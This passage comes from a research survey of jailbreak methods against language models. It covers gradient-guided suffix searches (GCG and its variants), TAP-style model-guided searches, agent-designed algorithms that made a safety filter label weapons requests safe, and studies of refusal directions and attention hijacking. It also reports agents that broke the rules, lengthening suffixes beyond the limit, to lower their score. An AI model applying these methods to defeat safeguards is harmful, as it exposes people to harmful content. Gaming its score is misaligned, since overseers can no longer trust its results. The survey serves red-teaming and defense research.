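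The loss is lower for suffix A because suffix A makes the exact opening more likely, but the exact opening is the wrong thing to measure. A reply that starts agreeably and then departs from the expected wording is still a success for the attacker, and suffix B produces many more such replies.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, checked for the same problem in a 500-step GCG search. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 suffixes and measured the share of requests on which each one worked. Neither the most successful suffix overall nor the most successful from the last step had the lowest loss. This is a demanding test of loss, because the candidates from one step differ by only a few tokens, and a fairly good measure could still fail to rank the best of 50 first.

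Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the problem by giving the early tokens more weight and penalizing common refusal phrases. With the new loss, the lowest-loss suffix in the last step was also the most successful. Liao and Sun had also given the early tokens extra weight, but this didn't fix the first-token failures. The penalty on refusals may explain the difference. The weights in Zhou and colleagues' printed formula can't explain it, because each one multiplies a probability, and taking the logarithm turns them all into a constant that is the same for every candidate.

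Loss can also be high when an attack has already worked. A model may comply without using the target opening, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that the usual loss needlessly penalizes this. For comparison, they measured the loss of Llama-3 8B on its own replies to harmless requests, which ranged from 0.04 to 0.24. GCG's losses stayed well above that range even after its prompts had begun to work, because the model was complying in words that did not match the target.

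Yang and colleagues then changed the objective to score only the first few tokens and added an instruction to the prompt specifying the intended form of reply. Average success on 200 requests rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. Some of that gain may come from the added instruction rather than the new objective. But the model and its safety training were the same in both tests, so much of the apparent resistance to GCG was resistance to producing particular wording.

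### Steady progress in loss, sudden progress in success

Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, tracked loss and success over a 500-step search. GCG's loss fell steadily, but the share of requests on which its suffix worked stayed low for a long time and then rose in irregular bursts. After about step 350, lower loss brought little or no further success. Xiao attributes this to GCG's shortsighted selection of the candidate with the lowest current loss, which may leave little room for later improvement.

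Steady progress can produce a late burst of successes, so a burst alone does not show that the loss was misleading. Suppose the chance of an agreeable first word rises steadily from 5% to 60%, and the model always produces its most probable word. The model will refuse until the agreeable word becomes the most probable one, and comply from then on. A shared suffix could bring many similar requests to that point within a few steps, producing a late burst.

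The plateau is better evidence of a mismatch between the search's score and attack success. After step 350, the score kept improving, but almost no additional attacks succeeded. The search could have been making already successful openings more likely instead of changing the responses that were still refusals.

Xiao's alternative, TACS, changes how the search chooses among candidates. Its score gives extra weight to the first tokens of the opening and includes an estimate of how much the next step could improve each candidate. It also penalizes candidates that this score favors much more than a simpler score does. With the same 500 steps and number of candidates per step, success against Llama-3 8B rose from 20.5% to 96.0% of 200 requests.

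If the figures are correct, GCG was already generating the changes it needed and discarding them. But they don't show that looking ahead was the main improvement, since success was still 80.5% without the look-ahead estimate and 89.5% without the correction. The extra weight on the first tokens could explain much of the remaining gain, but Xiao didn't report a test without it.

The comparison with other methods is also uncertain. Xiao reports 61.5% for Yang and colleagues' method on Llama-3 8B, but Yang and colleagues reported 85.2%, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points over three runs. Using the 85.2% figure reduces the advantage of TACS from 34.5 points to 10.8.

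It is unclear how many runs Xiao's percentages represent. Xiao says the tests follow Yang and colleagues' protocol, which averages three runs, but doesn't mention averaging. One run on 200 requests can produce only multiples of 0.5%, so the figures of 30.8% and 77.8% for Llama-2 7B can't come from a single run. They are consistent with an average of three runs, but 11.4% and 4.9%, in the same table, are not. The headline figures of 20.5% and 96.0% could each come from one run.

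The number of runs matters because GCG's results can vary widely. Yang and colleagues reported an average success rate of 31.5% for GCG on Llama-3 8B, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points. Three runs with success rates of 0%, 43% and 51.5%, for example, would produce those figures. Given that spread, a single run at 20.5% would be unremarkable, but one at 96.0% would be unusual.

The Llama-2 results have a more serious problem. Xiao reports eight success rates for suffixes that TACS optimized on Llama-2 7B, one for that model and seven for other models. All eight are identical, to the decimal, to the rates that Yang and colleagues had published for their own method. Independent experiments would not agree this closely by chance, and Xiao's paper doesn't explain the match. Until someone does, those eight rates are not evidence about TACS. The corresponding Llama-3 results differ from Yang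 and colleagues', but they should be independently replicated before anyone relies on the jump to 96.0%.

Xiao's basic observation is easier to believe than the size of the improvement, because Liao and Sun had already found, as had Zhou and colleagues, that the candidate with the lowest loss is often not the best one.

### Several short searches or one long one

GCG follows a single line of edits, so an unlucky early choice affects everything after it. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, which has the same lead author as *TACS*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) split the same 500-step budget across several searches. They ran ten searches of 30 steps, then chose four of the resulting suffixes and continued each for another 50 steps. Success against Llama-2 7B rose from 43.7% to 78.7% of 200 requests, averaged over three runs. The standard deviations were 1.2 and 3.5 points, so luck in individual runs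 is unlikely to explain the difference.

The new procedure also chose suffixes differently, adding two criteria to the average loss: the loss on the hardest half of the training requests and the share of requests whose loss was below a set level. It did so because an average over requests can hide failures, much as a sum over tokens can. The loss on a request doesn't drop to zero when the model begins to comply, so the search can keep lowering the average by reducing the loss on requests where the model already complies, possibly without any gain on the hardest ones.

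It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra searches, because Xiao and colleagues didn't report a version that ran several short searches and chose by average loss throughout. Success was 55.0% when they used the new criteria only to choose which four suffixes to continue, and 65.2% when they used them only for the final choice.

A separate experiment varied the number of initial searches while keeping the total at 500 steps. Starting with several searches generally produced suffixes that worked better on other models, and the best results often came from around ten. Even in this experiment, the effect of running more searches is hard to separate from the effect of the new selection criteria, because a single initial search leaves very few candidates to select from.

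The searches may have used different amounts of computation despite taking the same number of steps, since the search time fell from 471 to 195 minutes. The paper also repeats the experiment with suffixes optimized on another model, but according to a note under that table, its standard deviations are placeholders. The main Llama-2 result is more reliable, and it supports the combined procedure more than it supports breadth alone.

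### Search algorithms designed by AI agents

People made the improvements to GCG described so far, but *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents instead. An agent based on a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 received the code and results of 33 published methods. It wrote a new search algorithm, tested it with a fixed amount of computation, read the results and repeated the process for about 100 rounds. The algorithms searched for the attack suffixes, so the agent didn't write any attack text itself.

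In one experiment, agents developed algorithms to make GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that developers can use as a filter, label harmful requests as safe. The agents worked on one request, and the researchers tested the results on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Method | Loss on the first request | Loss on the new requests | Success on the new requests |
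|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agent's algorithm, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent's algorithm, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The three published methods had by far the lowest loss on the first request and the least success on the new ones. A near-zero loss on one request therefore did not indicate a generally strong attack. However, loss on the new requests correctly ranked all five methods by success.

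That agreement makes sense because the target was the filter's complete verdict rather than the agreeable beginning of a longer answer. Once the filter outputs "safe", the attack has succeeded. Producing the target also counted as success in Zou and colleagues' exact-text test. These results suggest that target loss works well when the target is the attacker's goal and much less well when it only stands in for that goal. A loss curve from an attack on a filter may therefore be easier to interpret than one from an attack on a chatbot.

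In another experiment, agents developed algorithms that forced three small models to produce random tokens. The researchers then used the algorithms for prompt injection attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist them. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning. Only the algorithms had to transfer to the new model, because each one searched for new suffixes with full access to Meta-SecAlign.

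The agents' score was the average loss, so they ran into the same problem as GCG. After one Claude agent ran out of real improvements, it made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random starting values and began new searches from its previous best suffix. These changes lowered the loss sharply but didn't help on new requests. An agent based on GPT-5.5 found that it could almost eliminate the loss by putting the target text in the starting prompt, which didn't improve the search. Selecting by loss can fail for algorithms as well as suffixes, and in both cases testing on new requests exposed the error.

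Most of the agents' progress came from combining and tuning existing methods. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 on the random-token task when it started with the full collection of methods, compared with 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. Even so, recombination was enough to beat every published method in the comparison, so those methods had not come close to the limits of gradient-guided search.

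### How much a failed search can prove

Published results for GCG against Llama-2 7B show how much its success depends on the search. Each row below gives the share of requests on which GCG succeeded when researchers used only the suffix it selected. AdvBench and HarmBench are public collections of harmful requests.

| Study | Requests from | Suffix | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | AdvBench | One for each request | 56% |
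| Zou and colleagues | AdvBench | Shared | 84% |
| Liao and Sun | AdvBench | One for each request | 20% |
| Liao and Sun | AdvBench | Shared | 23% |
| Yang and colleagues | HarmBench | Shared | 50.8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | HarmBench | Shared | 43.7% |
| Xiao | HarmBench | Shared | 30.8% |

The studies used different judges, settings and samples of requests, so the rows are not directly comparable. But treating one of these numbers as the strength of Llama-2's safeguard could still give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four. Liao and Sun raised the attack success rate from 20% to 77% without any further searching, by testing the candidates the search had discarded.

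A search can fail because the model has few weak points near the starting prompt. It can also fail because the loss steered the search away from them, the program discarded a working candidate, or the run was unlucky. If one run in three fails by chance, three in a row will fail only about 4% of the time. Repeating a search therefore protects against bad luck, but not against a misleading loss, which affects every run in much the same way.

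Testing too few requests can also make a defense look perfect when it isn't. Kumar and colleagues tested a defense called circuit breakers, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. They tried 200 generated suffixes on each of 100 requests, and none succeeded. When they extended the test to all 520 requests in AdvBench, the attack succeeded on ten. A random sample of 100 would have missed all ten about 12% of the time. The original 100 were also harder than average, since Liao and Sun had chosen 56 of them from requests on which an earlier search had failed. The defense was still strong, failing on only about 2% of the 520 requests.

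A failed search is more informative when the same search has also been run against an undefended copy of the model. If it usually succeeds there and fails against the defended version with the same budget, the defense has made that kind of search harder. The defense may have removed the weak points, or it may only have made them harder to find by following the loss. To find out which, a tester needs attacks that don't depend on the same loss, such as evolutionary searches, rewriting by another model, or manual attempts by people.

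A successful search is much easier to interpret than a failed one. One suffix that reliably produces a harmful response proves that the safeguard has a gap, however inefficient the search that found it. This is why *Claudini* proposes attacks designed by AI agents as a minimum test for new defenses. A defense that fails the test is clearly weak against an attacker with full access to the model. If a defense passes, it has resisted a stronger and more varied search than GCG, but its developers still know only that those agents failed to break it with that budget and that loss.

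## What optimized suffixes change inside the model

A gradient-guided search can find a suffix that turns a refusal into an answer, but neither the suffix nor its loss explains why the model responds differently. Researchers who have the model's parameters can investigate why by recording its internal state with and without the suffix, then altering that state to see whether the response changes.

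A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and revises the list over a series of layers. The list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a particular pattern of change across the numbers. Part of each layer works on one token at a time. The other part, called attention, moves information between tokens through several heads, each of which adds a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens to the current one.

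In the models discussed here, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a suffix placed after the request can't change the activations at the request's own tokens. It can affect only the chat-template tokens, which are a few fixed markers that end the user's message and open the model's turn, and the tokens of the reply. The model computes the first token of its reply from the activations at the last of these markers.

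### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in the activations that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, recorded the activations at one layer and one template token, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}_i^{\text{harmful}}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{a}_j^{\text{harmless}}.$$

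Each combination of layer and template token gives one candidate for $\mathbf{r}$. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests while changing other behavior least.

A difference between averages proves little by itself, because harmful and harmless requests also differ in subject and vocabulary. The stronger evidence comes from removing or adding the direction while the model runs. To remove it, they subtracted the part of every activation that lies along it,

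$$\mathbf{a}'=\mathbf{a}-(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length one. If an activation were just the two numbers (3, 4) and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ pointed along the first, this would leave (0, 4). To add the direction, they simply added $\mathbf{r}$ to the activations at one layer.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests on 13 open-weight models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing one direction from the models' activations sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

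These tests show that the direction affects refusal, but they don't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues say it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Removing it also doesn't always stop a model from refusing. When they permanently removed it from Llama-2 7B, the model complied with 79.9% of 159 harmful requests without its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but with only 22.6% when the prompt was included. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B. Some of Llama-2's refusals therefore seem to depend on something this direction doesn't capture.

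Arditi and colleagues also tested whether an adversarial suffix acts on the same direction. They took 128 requests that Qwen 1.8B refused and ran each one alone, with an optimized suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strong with the random suffix. With the optimized one, it fell to about the level of a harmless request. In the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction, attention had moved from the request to the suffix. The experiment was well controlled, but it covered only one suffix and one small model.

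Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied far more suffixes. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests, for each of four models, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. That makes 990,000 trials per model. For each trial they measured how far the suffix pushed the activations away from the refusal direction,

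$$\Delta=\mathbf{a}_{\text{request}}\cdot\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{a}_{\text{request+suffix}}\cdot\mathbf{r}.$$

Suffixes that pushed the model's activations further away from the refusal direction transferred to more requests. Requests that activated this direction less before a suffix was added were easier to attack. Shifts in other directions mattered less, and how much they mattered depended on the model.

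Similarity between requests poorly predicted whether a suffix optimized for one would work on another. It explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, and adding each request's vulnerability and each suffix's strength raised this to between 61% and 79%. Some suffixes failed on the request GCG had optimized them for but succeeded on others. The suffix found by searching against one request therefore often has little to do with that request's subject.

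### Attention hijacking

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, investigated why some suffixes work on so many requests. They ran GCG against Gemma 2 2B on 300 requests, one at a time, and also kept suffixes from intermediate steps, for a total of 1,200 suffixes. Those from the same run are related, so they don't amount to 1,200 independent results. Most of the suffixes worked on at least 15 (more than 2%) of the 741 harmful requests they were tested on, and the strongest worked on 20–60%.

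To find out how the suffixes work, researchers reran a sample of 1,000 successful attacks, each time preventing one group of later tokens from attending to the suffix at any layer. Nearly every attack failed when they did this to the chat-template tokens, but attacks failed only occasionally when they did it to the reply's own tokens.

The suffix does more at the template tokens than produce an agreeable opening, although the opening accounts for part of its effect. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by writing the start of the model's reply themselves. When they supplied an agreeable first word, blocking the route from the suffix to the template tokens still defeated nearly all the attacks. When they supplied a full agreeable opening, blocking that route defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

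The experiment is good evidence about cause because only the blocked route changed between runs, while the prompt, suffix and model stayed the same. It establishes that these attacks on Gemma 2 need the route from the suffix to the template tokens, but it doesn't show what the suffix changes at those tokens. Blocking the route is much like deleting the suffix at the moment the model begins its reply, so it isn't surprising that the attacks fail.

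In a second experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether changing the attention output at the template tokens is enough to make a failed attack succeed. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same request, then copied this output from each successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The copied output included information from the request as well as the suffix, so the result is clearer evidence that the template tokens matter than that the suffix alone does.

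They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last template token. Let $\mathbf{c}_T$ be what attention brings there from a group of tokens $T$, and let $\mathbf{y}$ be the total from all tokens. The group's dominance is

$$D_T=\frac{\mathbf{c}_T\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert^2}.$$

If the groups cover the whole prompt without overlapping, their dominance scores add up to one. In the upper half of the model's layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of random words, ordinary sentences, style instructions or handwritten jailbreaks, and the harmful request contributed very little. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

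Suffixes that hijacked more strongly also tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55 on Gemma 2 and 0.62 on Qwen 2.5, each at a layer where the relationship was especially strong. A correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation in rank unexplained. The relationship also held among attacks that ended in refusal, so it isn't just a side effect of the model complying.

Hijacking also increased during the searches, even though GCG's loss doesn't take attention into account. When Ben-Tov and colleagues changed the objective to also encourage hijacking, the average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1. The rise on Qwen 2.5, from 35.1% to 38.6%, was too small to be sure of.

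Weakening the route had the opposite effect. On sets of attacks chosen to have a 60% success rate, scaling down the strongest 1% of attention connections from the user's message to the template tokens cut success to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most 2.2 points. However, the suffixes came from searches against the unaltered models. A new search might find a way around the change, so the result is better evidence of how existing suffixes work than of how well the defense would hold up.

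### Weaker refusal or stronger agreement

A model could stop refusing because its internal signals for refusal weaken or because signals for agreement outweigh them. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined both possibilities by comparing seven attack methods on five Llama and Vicuna models. In each model, they identified the attention head that most favored a refusal word such as "Sorry" on harmful requests, and the one that most favored an agreeable word such as "Sure" on harmless requests.

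The table gives their results for Llama-2 7B. A score of 1 equals a head's average activity on plain harmful requests for the refusal head, and on harmless requests for the agreement head.

| Prompt | Kind of attack | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | None | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful request | None | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG | Gradient-guided | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | Model-guided | 0.98 | 1.00 |
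| DeepInception | Fictional scenario | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM | Request hidden in another task | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon | Request recast as code | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GPTFuzz | Evolutionary | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN | Evolutionary | 0.02 | 0.76 |

GCG raised the agreement head from −0.0241 to 0.9819 but left the refusal head almost unchanged, at 0.9997. The fictional scenarios raised agreement and nearly eliminated the refusal signal. The two evolutionary methods mostly weakened refusal and barely affected agreement. He et al. conclude that every attack suppresses refusal and strengthens agreement, but on this model the GCG result supports only the claim about agreement. GCG did lower the refusal head somewhat, to 0.85, on both Llama-2 13B and Llama-3 8B.

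The result for GCG makes sense because its objective rewards an agreeable opening and doesn't directly penalize refusal. It may be compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, despite the apparent conflict, because the two measurements are different. Many heads can contribute to the refusal direction, and one may stay active while their total contribution falls. The models may also differ.

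Two of the model's 1,024 heads give a very incomplete account of it. PAIR and GCG have almost identical scores in the table, but when He and colleagues translated the activations for one example of each into words, refusal words dominated for PAIR and agreeable words for GCG. They identified the heads by their association with certain words and did not test whether switching them off changed the response. Ben-Tov and colleagues' blocking experiment is stronger evidence about cause, although it covers only GCG.

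He et al. also tracked the signals through whole replies. In one example, an AutoDAN prompt first produced a strong refusal signal, and the model began by refusing. The signal then faded, and the model gave the harmful content. A judge that reads only the beginning of the reply would miss that content.

### Optimizing a suffix against the refusal direction

If the refusal direction controls refusal, a search could try to suppress that direction instead of producing a chosen opening. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) took this approach with Llama-2 7B. It kept GCG's token-swapping method but replaced the target loss with a measure of the refusal direction's strength. Some versions measured the strength at one layer or one token, and another measured it at every layer and token.

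Each search ran for 200 steps, and the resulting suffix was tested on new harmful requests. The table shows the share of responses that each judge counted as a success. LlamaGuard and HarmBench supply models that label harmful content.

| Condition | No stock refusal phrase | Harmful, LlamaGuard | Harmful, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
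| Suffix aimed at one layer and token | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suffix aimed at all layers and tokens | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed from the activations | 98% | 54% | 62% |

According to two of the three judges, the new suffixes almost never produced a harmful answer. Far more often, they changed how the model declined or made it say something harmless. Phrase matching, the third judge, makes the attack aimed at all layers and tokens look nearly as effective as removing the direction, but it also counted 39% of the responses to plain requests as successes. The other two judges found no harmful content in those responses.

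Cakar and colleagues suggest that refusal may be spread across the model, because the broadest objective did best. They also offer a simpler explanation, that measuring the direction in more places gives the search more information. The harm judges' results are inconclusive, since LlamaGuard ranks the broadest objective first but HarmBench ranks it below the narrowest. There was only one suffix per objective, so the differences could also be due to chance.

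The evidence on larger models is even less direct. In their summary, Cakar and colleagues say that larger models resist both attacks on activations and ordinary suffix attacks, within the limited computing power they had. But their results for different model sizes come from another method, Soft-GCG, which still optimizes for a chosen opening to the response. Its success rate on Google's Gemma 3 models, measured by phrase matching, fell from 57.7% at 1 billion parameters to 33.6% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. They reported 100% for the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, but its responses had become incoherent.

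Cakar and colleagues propose that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way. But Arditi and colleagues could still disable refusal in Qwen 72B by removing one direction, with 78.0% success on harmful requests, so size alone evidently doesn't make the single direction unimportant, at least in that model. Cakar and colleagues also warn that Gemma 3's large vocabulary makes the search harder, but all its sizes share that vocabulary, so it can't explain the decline by itself. The fixed limit of 500 steps may also have been too low for the 12-billion-parameter model.

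### One refusal direction or several

Models may refuse a request because it is harmful, is too vague to answer, needs an ability the model lacks, or treats the model as a person. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92, while those for general safety refusals and incomplete requests were nearly perpendicular, at 0.13. Repeated estimates within one category usually had a similarity above 0.95, so the differences between categories are unlikely to be sampling noise.

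Yet adding any of the 11 directions at high strength made Gemma refuse almost everything. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control over whether the model refuses, while the choice of direction affects the reason it gives. But differences between directions can't show up in refusal rates when the model refuses nearly every prompt. At a lower strength, refusal of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction, while refusal of harmful ones stayed between 91% and 99%.

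Removing directions is a more useful test, but the results depend heavily on how researchers estimate the direction. Joad and colleagues built two directions for Gemma from the same dataset, each from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts but with different selection rules. Removing one stopped 1.8% of the model's usual refusals, and removing the other stopped 75.8%. A weak result from one direction may therefore reflect a poor estimate rather than several separate refusal mechanisms.

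The same problem affects their evidence for a shared core of refusal. According to their summary, a direction that mixes all 11 categories stopped 87.1% of Qwen 7B's refusals. In their detailed results, that figure is for a direction built from a single dataset, and the basic mixing method averaged 35.0% over five runs.

Removing the more effective of Gemma's two directions stopped 95.7% of refusals in the safety and content-policy categories, but only 25.0% of refusals of vague or impossible requests. Removing directions built in the same way stopped 92.4% and 75.7% of these refusals, respectively, in Qwen 7B, and 64.5% and 53.3% in Llama-3 8B. One well-chosen direction therefore accounts for most refusals of harmful requests in all three models, though the majority is smaller in Llama-3. In Gemma, it accounts for a much smaller share of the other refusals.

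Joad and colleagues also checked whether the directions reflect the reason for refusing or just the subject of the prompts. They had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts used to build a direction so that they kept their subject but invited a different kind of refusal. For example, a harmful request could become one that the model is unable to carry out. They rebuilt the direction from the rewritten prompts, added it to Gemma's activations, and classified the reasons Gemma gave for refusing 50 harmful requests.

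Steering Gemma with a direction derived from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited its abilities or nature from 6 to 26 of 50. The baseline was Gemma without steering, so steering of any kind might have caused some of the increase. But in a separate test, steering Gemma with the general safety direction produced only refusals that cited safety, so the rewriting probably did change what the direction controls.

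Rewriting the safety prompts as unclear requests, or as requests involving images or sound, had no such effect. In the three opposite rewritings, safety-based refusals rose from 26 of 50 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance. The experiment supports some separation between subject and reason, but it concerns which refusal the model gives and is little evidence of how a suffix makes the model comply.

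For suffix attacks, the single direction remains a useful approximation. These attacks target refusals of harmful requests, which one direction largely controls in at least some models. Ball and colleagues also found that movement away from this direction predicted transfer better than movement in other directions. But Cakar and colleagues' results suggest that weakening the direction with a suffix is often not enough to get a harmful answer.

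### A flaw in safety training or in how models use context

Suffixes probably exploit a general weakness. *Claudini*'s searches forced models to produce random tokens and follow injected instructions, and neither task requires the model to abandon a refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that GCG suffixes had unusually high dominance when appended to harmless instructions. A search with access to the model's gradients can apparently find strings that have far too much influence in the context, whatever the task.

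That can't be the whole explanation for jailbreaks, because the model still answers the harmful request after a successful attack. Information about the request must therefore reach the reply, probably because the reply's tokens can draw on the request directly, even when it has little influence at the template tokens. The suffix interferes at the point where the model would normally begin a refusal, but leaves enough of the request available for the model to carry it out.

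*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on more varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more directions and weaken attacks that remove a single direction. This suggests that refusal is concentrated in one direction at least partly because of how developers train models. The same change may not protect against suffixes, because removing a direction is a different kind of attack.

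Most plausibly, therefore, a short string can dominate attention whatever the task, and safety training makes refusal especially easy to disrupt in this way. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same suffixes also make models ignore harmless instructions, such as a required length or format. If the suffixes do so as often as they defeat refusals, the problem lies mainly in how models use context, and better refusal training would leave much of it unsolved. If the models still follow those instructions, the weakness is mostly in the refusal training.

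## Model-guided search: abrupt jumps from refusal to compliance

An attacker who can only send prompts and read replies can still run a model-guided search, in which a language model reads the earlier attempts and writes the next prompt. The search produces a record in ordinary language, often including the attacking model's notes on what to change. In the best-known example, attempts tend to score at the bottom of the scale until one suddenly works. That pattern could come from the safeguard or from how the search scores attempts.

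### How TAP revises a prompt

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, introduced a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). One language model acts as the attacker and another, GPT-4 in their main experiments, as the judge. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker reads an earlier prompt, the target's reply and its score, writes a short note on what to improve, and produces several revised prompts.
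2. The judge removes any revision that no longer asks for the same information as the original request.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.
4. If an answer scores 10, the search stops. Otherwise, at most ten prompts, those with the highest scores, go on to the next round.

TAP builds on PAIR, which follows a single line of revisions. As *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) explains, PAIR's attacker sees the whole history but the target sees only the current prompt. A change in the target's reply therefore can't be the gradual effect of earlier prompts.

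TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 requests to GPT-4 Turbo, using an average of 22.5 queries per request. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, but researchers still build on TAP, as in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026).

TAP gives every refusal and every irrelevant reply a 1, counts only a 10 as success, and leaves 2 to 9 for partial answers. Mehrotra and colleagues evidently expected intermediate scores, because their instructions show the attacker how to respond to a 2 or a 6.

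The intermediate scores made little difference. When Mehrotra and colleagues switched to a judge that answered only yes or no, TAP succeeded on 86% of requests with 23.4 queries. This success rate differs from the one with intermediate scores by two points, or one request. With a yes-or-no judge, all failed prompts tie, so the choice of which ten to keep is arbitrary.

The scores may have had few chances to affect the search. TAP began with four revisions and made up to four more from each, so it could send 20 prompts before it had more than ten to choose from and used the scores to eliminate any. Searches averaged 22.5 queries, so many probably ended before that point. The attacker also read the target's replies, and a refusal that includes a reason may be more useful than a score.

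### From 1 to 10 in one step

In *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models*, Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues (2024) examined how TAP's scores changed from round to round. The scores were mostly flat, then jumped from 1 to 10 in a single step. The researchers concluded that TAP usually has no gradual rise in scores to follow, and designed a search that looks for prompts unlike the earlier ones.

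This is weak evidence for a general pattern because the published plot covers only two requests. TAP also stops at the first score of 10, so every successful run must end with a rise to 10. Scores between 2 and 9 rarely came before that rise, which is the informative part of the result.

Some of the jumps may also be judging errors. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge in their main experiments. When Mehrotra and colleagues had tried this with TAP, GPT-3.5 marked failed attempts as successes so often that most searches stopped early. TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo, as graded by GPT-4, fell from 84% of requests to 4% with this change of judge. If GPT-3.5 also scored the two plotted searches, a jump to 10 could be a harmless reply that was scored incorrectly.

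Zhao and colleagues also found that TAP depends heavily on its judge. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the judge raised TAP's success rate on Vicuna from 10% to 54% of requests, but left it at 8% on a Llama model. On GPT-4o mini, their own method succeeded on 87% of requests and TAP on 17%, but they gave every method 15 minutes per request, which put the slower TAP at a disadvantage. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that refining earlier prompts doesn't work.

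One way to limit such errors is to review apparent successes separately instead of relying on the score that guides the search. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a fast judge guided the search, and five models from different companies later reviewed each apparent success. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of them rated the response harmful.

### A steep boundary or a coarse scale

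If the judge was right, a jump has two main explanations. The boundary may be steep, so that one revision takes the model from almost always refusing to almost never refusing. Or refusal may become gradually less likely while the score stays at 1, because the scale gives every refusal the same grade.

An invented example shows why the scores alone can't distinguish them:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
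|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusal, steep boundary | 98% | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Chance of refusal, gradual change | 98% | 85% | 65% | 30% |
| Likely score in either case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Mehrotra and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, set the target's temperature to zero where they could. At that setting, the model will usually refuse as long as it is more likely to begin with a refusal than with compliance, so a gradual change in that likelihood can look sudden, as it can in a GCG search. A single reply shows which side of the boundary a prompt is on but not how close it is to the boundary, so even a perfect judge with a very fine scale would record a jump.

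To tell which explanation is right, a researcher could send every prompt in the record many times at an ordinary temperature and count the refusals. The refusal rate would stay near 100% until the last revision if the boundary is steep, and would start falling earlier if the change is gradual. A second judge should check the replies, since a change in one judge's errors could look like a change in the model.

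TAP's attacker can rewrite the whole prompt at once, so the refusal rate can drop sharply between two prompts even if it would fall gradually over a series of smaller changes. The researcher would also need to test intermediate wordings to tell whether the change is abrupt.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, took this kind of measurement for a different attack, which makes many random changes to a prompt without learning from the results. For each harmful request, Biroli made 100 altered versions, mostly by adding noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, and sampled 300 replies to each. The proposed formula for the chance of an unsafe reply to version $a$ of request $b$ is

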